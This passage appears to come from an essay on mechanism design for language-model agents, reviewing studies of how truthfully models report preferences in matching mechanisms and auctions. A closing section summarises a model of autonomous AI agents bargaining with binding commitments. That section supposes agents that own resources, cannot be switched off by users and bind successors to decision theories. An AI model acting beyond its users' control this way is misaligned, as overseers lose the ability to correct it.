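People often misreport even when honesty is their best choice, but language models can report truthfully more often. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ranking schools, nurseries or employers. The table compares how often the models reported their true rankings with how often people did in earlier experiments.

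| Mechanism | Is honesty always best? | People who were honest | Models that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The comparison in the last row is less exact because the instructions differed. The models were less reliable under top trading cycles, a more complicated mechanism. Gemini's reports there were mostly honest only 70% to 90% of the time, even though honesty is always the best strategy. Under a mechanism that rewards manipulation, the models often misreported and gained from it.

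Some of the models' written reasoning included the mechanism's name and its best strategy, although neither appeared in the prompts. These well-known mechanisms were probably in the models' training data, so the results may not carry over to a new mechanism.

In auctions, a model can apply a familiar strategy to the wrong rules. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid. Bidding below value makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. Across the four models, the average bid in the second-price auction was $0.50 to $5.30 too low. When the price instead rose in steps and the models had only to decide whether to stay in, the gap shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20. Listing the possible payoffs also cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made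 mistakes, and report that more capable models already bid close to their true values.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction with VCG payments 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so only once but otherwise bid close to its value. In every trial, the good went to the bidder who valued it most.

Small errors of this kind do little harm under Groves payments. If an assistant in the uniform example always reported 88% of the buyer's value, and the seller was honest, the pair would lose only 1.4% of the possible gains from trade. Errors matter more with side bets because one agent's mistake changes what another party pays. If a rival's assistant reports 3 instead of 2 in 5% of cases, an honest buyer whose value is 2 expects to lose 0.06 when valuations match 90% of the time, but 1.28 when they match 51% of the time. None of these experiments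 tested side bets or the expected-externality mechanism, in which honesty is best only on average.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that VCG payments cannot guarantee honesty from language models because a model's preferences may change with its prompt, while the theory assumes that each party has one fixed valuation. Wording does affect behaviour. In Hoshino and colleagues' study, models were honest less often when the same problem involved jobs instead of schools. But if an assistant acts for a user, only the user's valuation counts, and it doesn't change with the prompt. Honesty about that valuation is still the user's best choice, so the practical problem is getting the assistant to report it accurately. Once the user has stated a value, a few lines of ordinary code can submit it without relying on a language model to work out a strategy.

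### Agents with goals of their own

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. In the model, two agents bargain on their own behalf and can make binding commitments before they negotiate. They might be dividing computing power, settling a lawsuit or deciding what values to give an AI system they train together.

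Each agent eventually commits to a program that sets its demands and what it will do if talks fail. An agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other's program would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. If one agent commits to demanding 50% and the other 70%, they cannot agree, and each falls back on its outside option, which may be conflict.

Such agents might meet some of the conditions better than assistants do. They could own what they bargain over, and no user could switch them off for a single trade. DiGiovanni suggests that tools for inspecting an AI system's internal workings could make its commitments verifiable. An agent might also partly bind itself by handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, a general rule for choosing between actions.

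When agents are better able to commit, they also have more chances to lose a trade by making incompatible demands, even if both can prove their types. DiGiovanni's model lets agents commit at different times, and an agent might refuse to learn about the other's commitments to avoid being influenced by them.

The model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. DiGiovanni expects real agents to have private information but doubts that this would change which measures against conflict are most promising. In ordinary trade, however, private information creates the deficit.

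DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they reach an equilibrium. Posted prices and Groves payments keep agents honest without either assumption, but the expected-externality mechanism and side bets need both.
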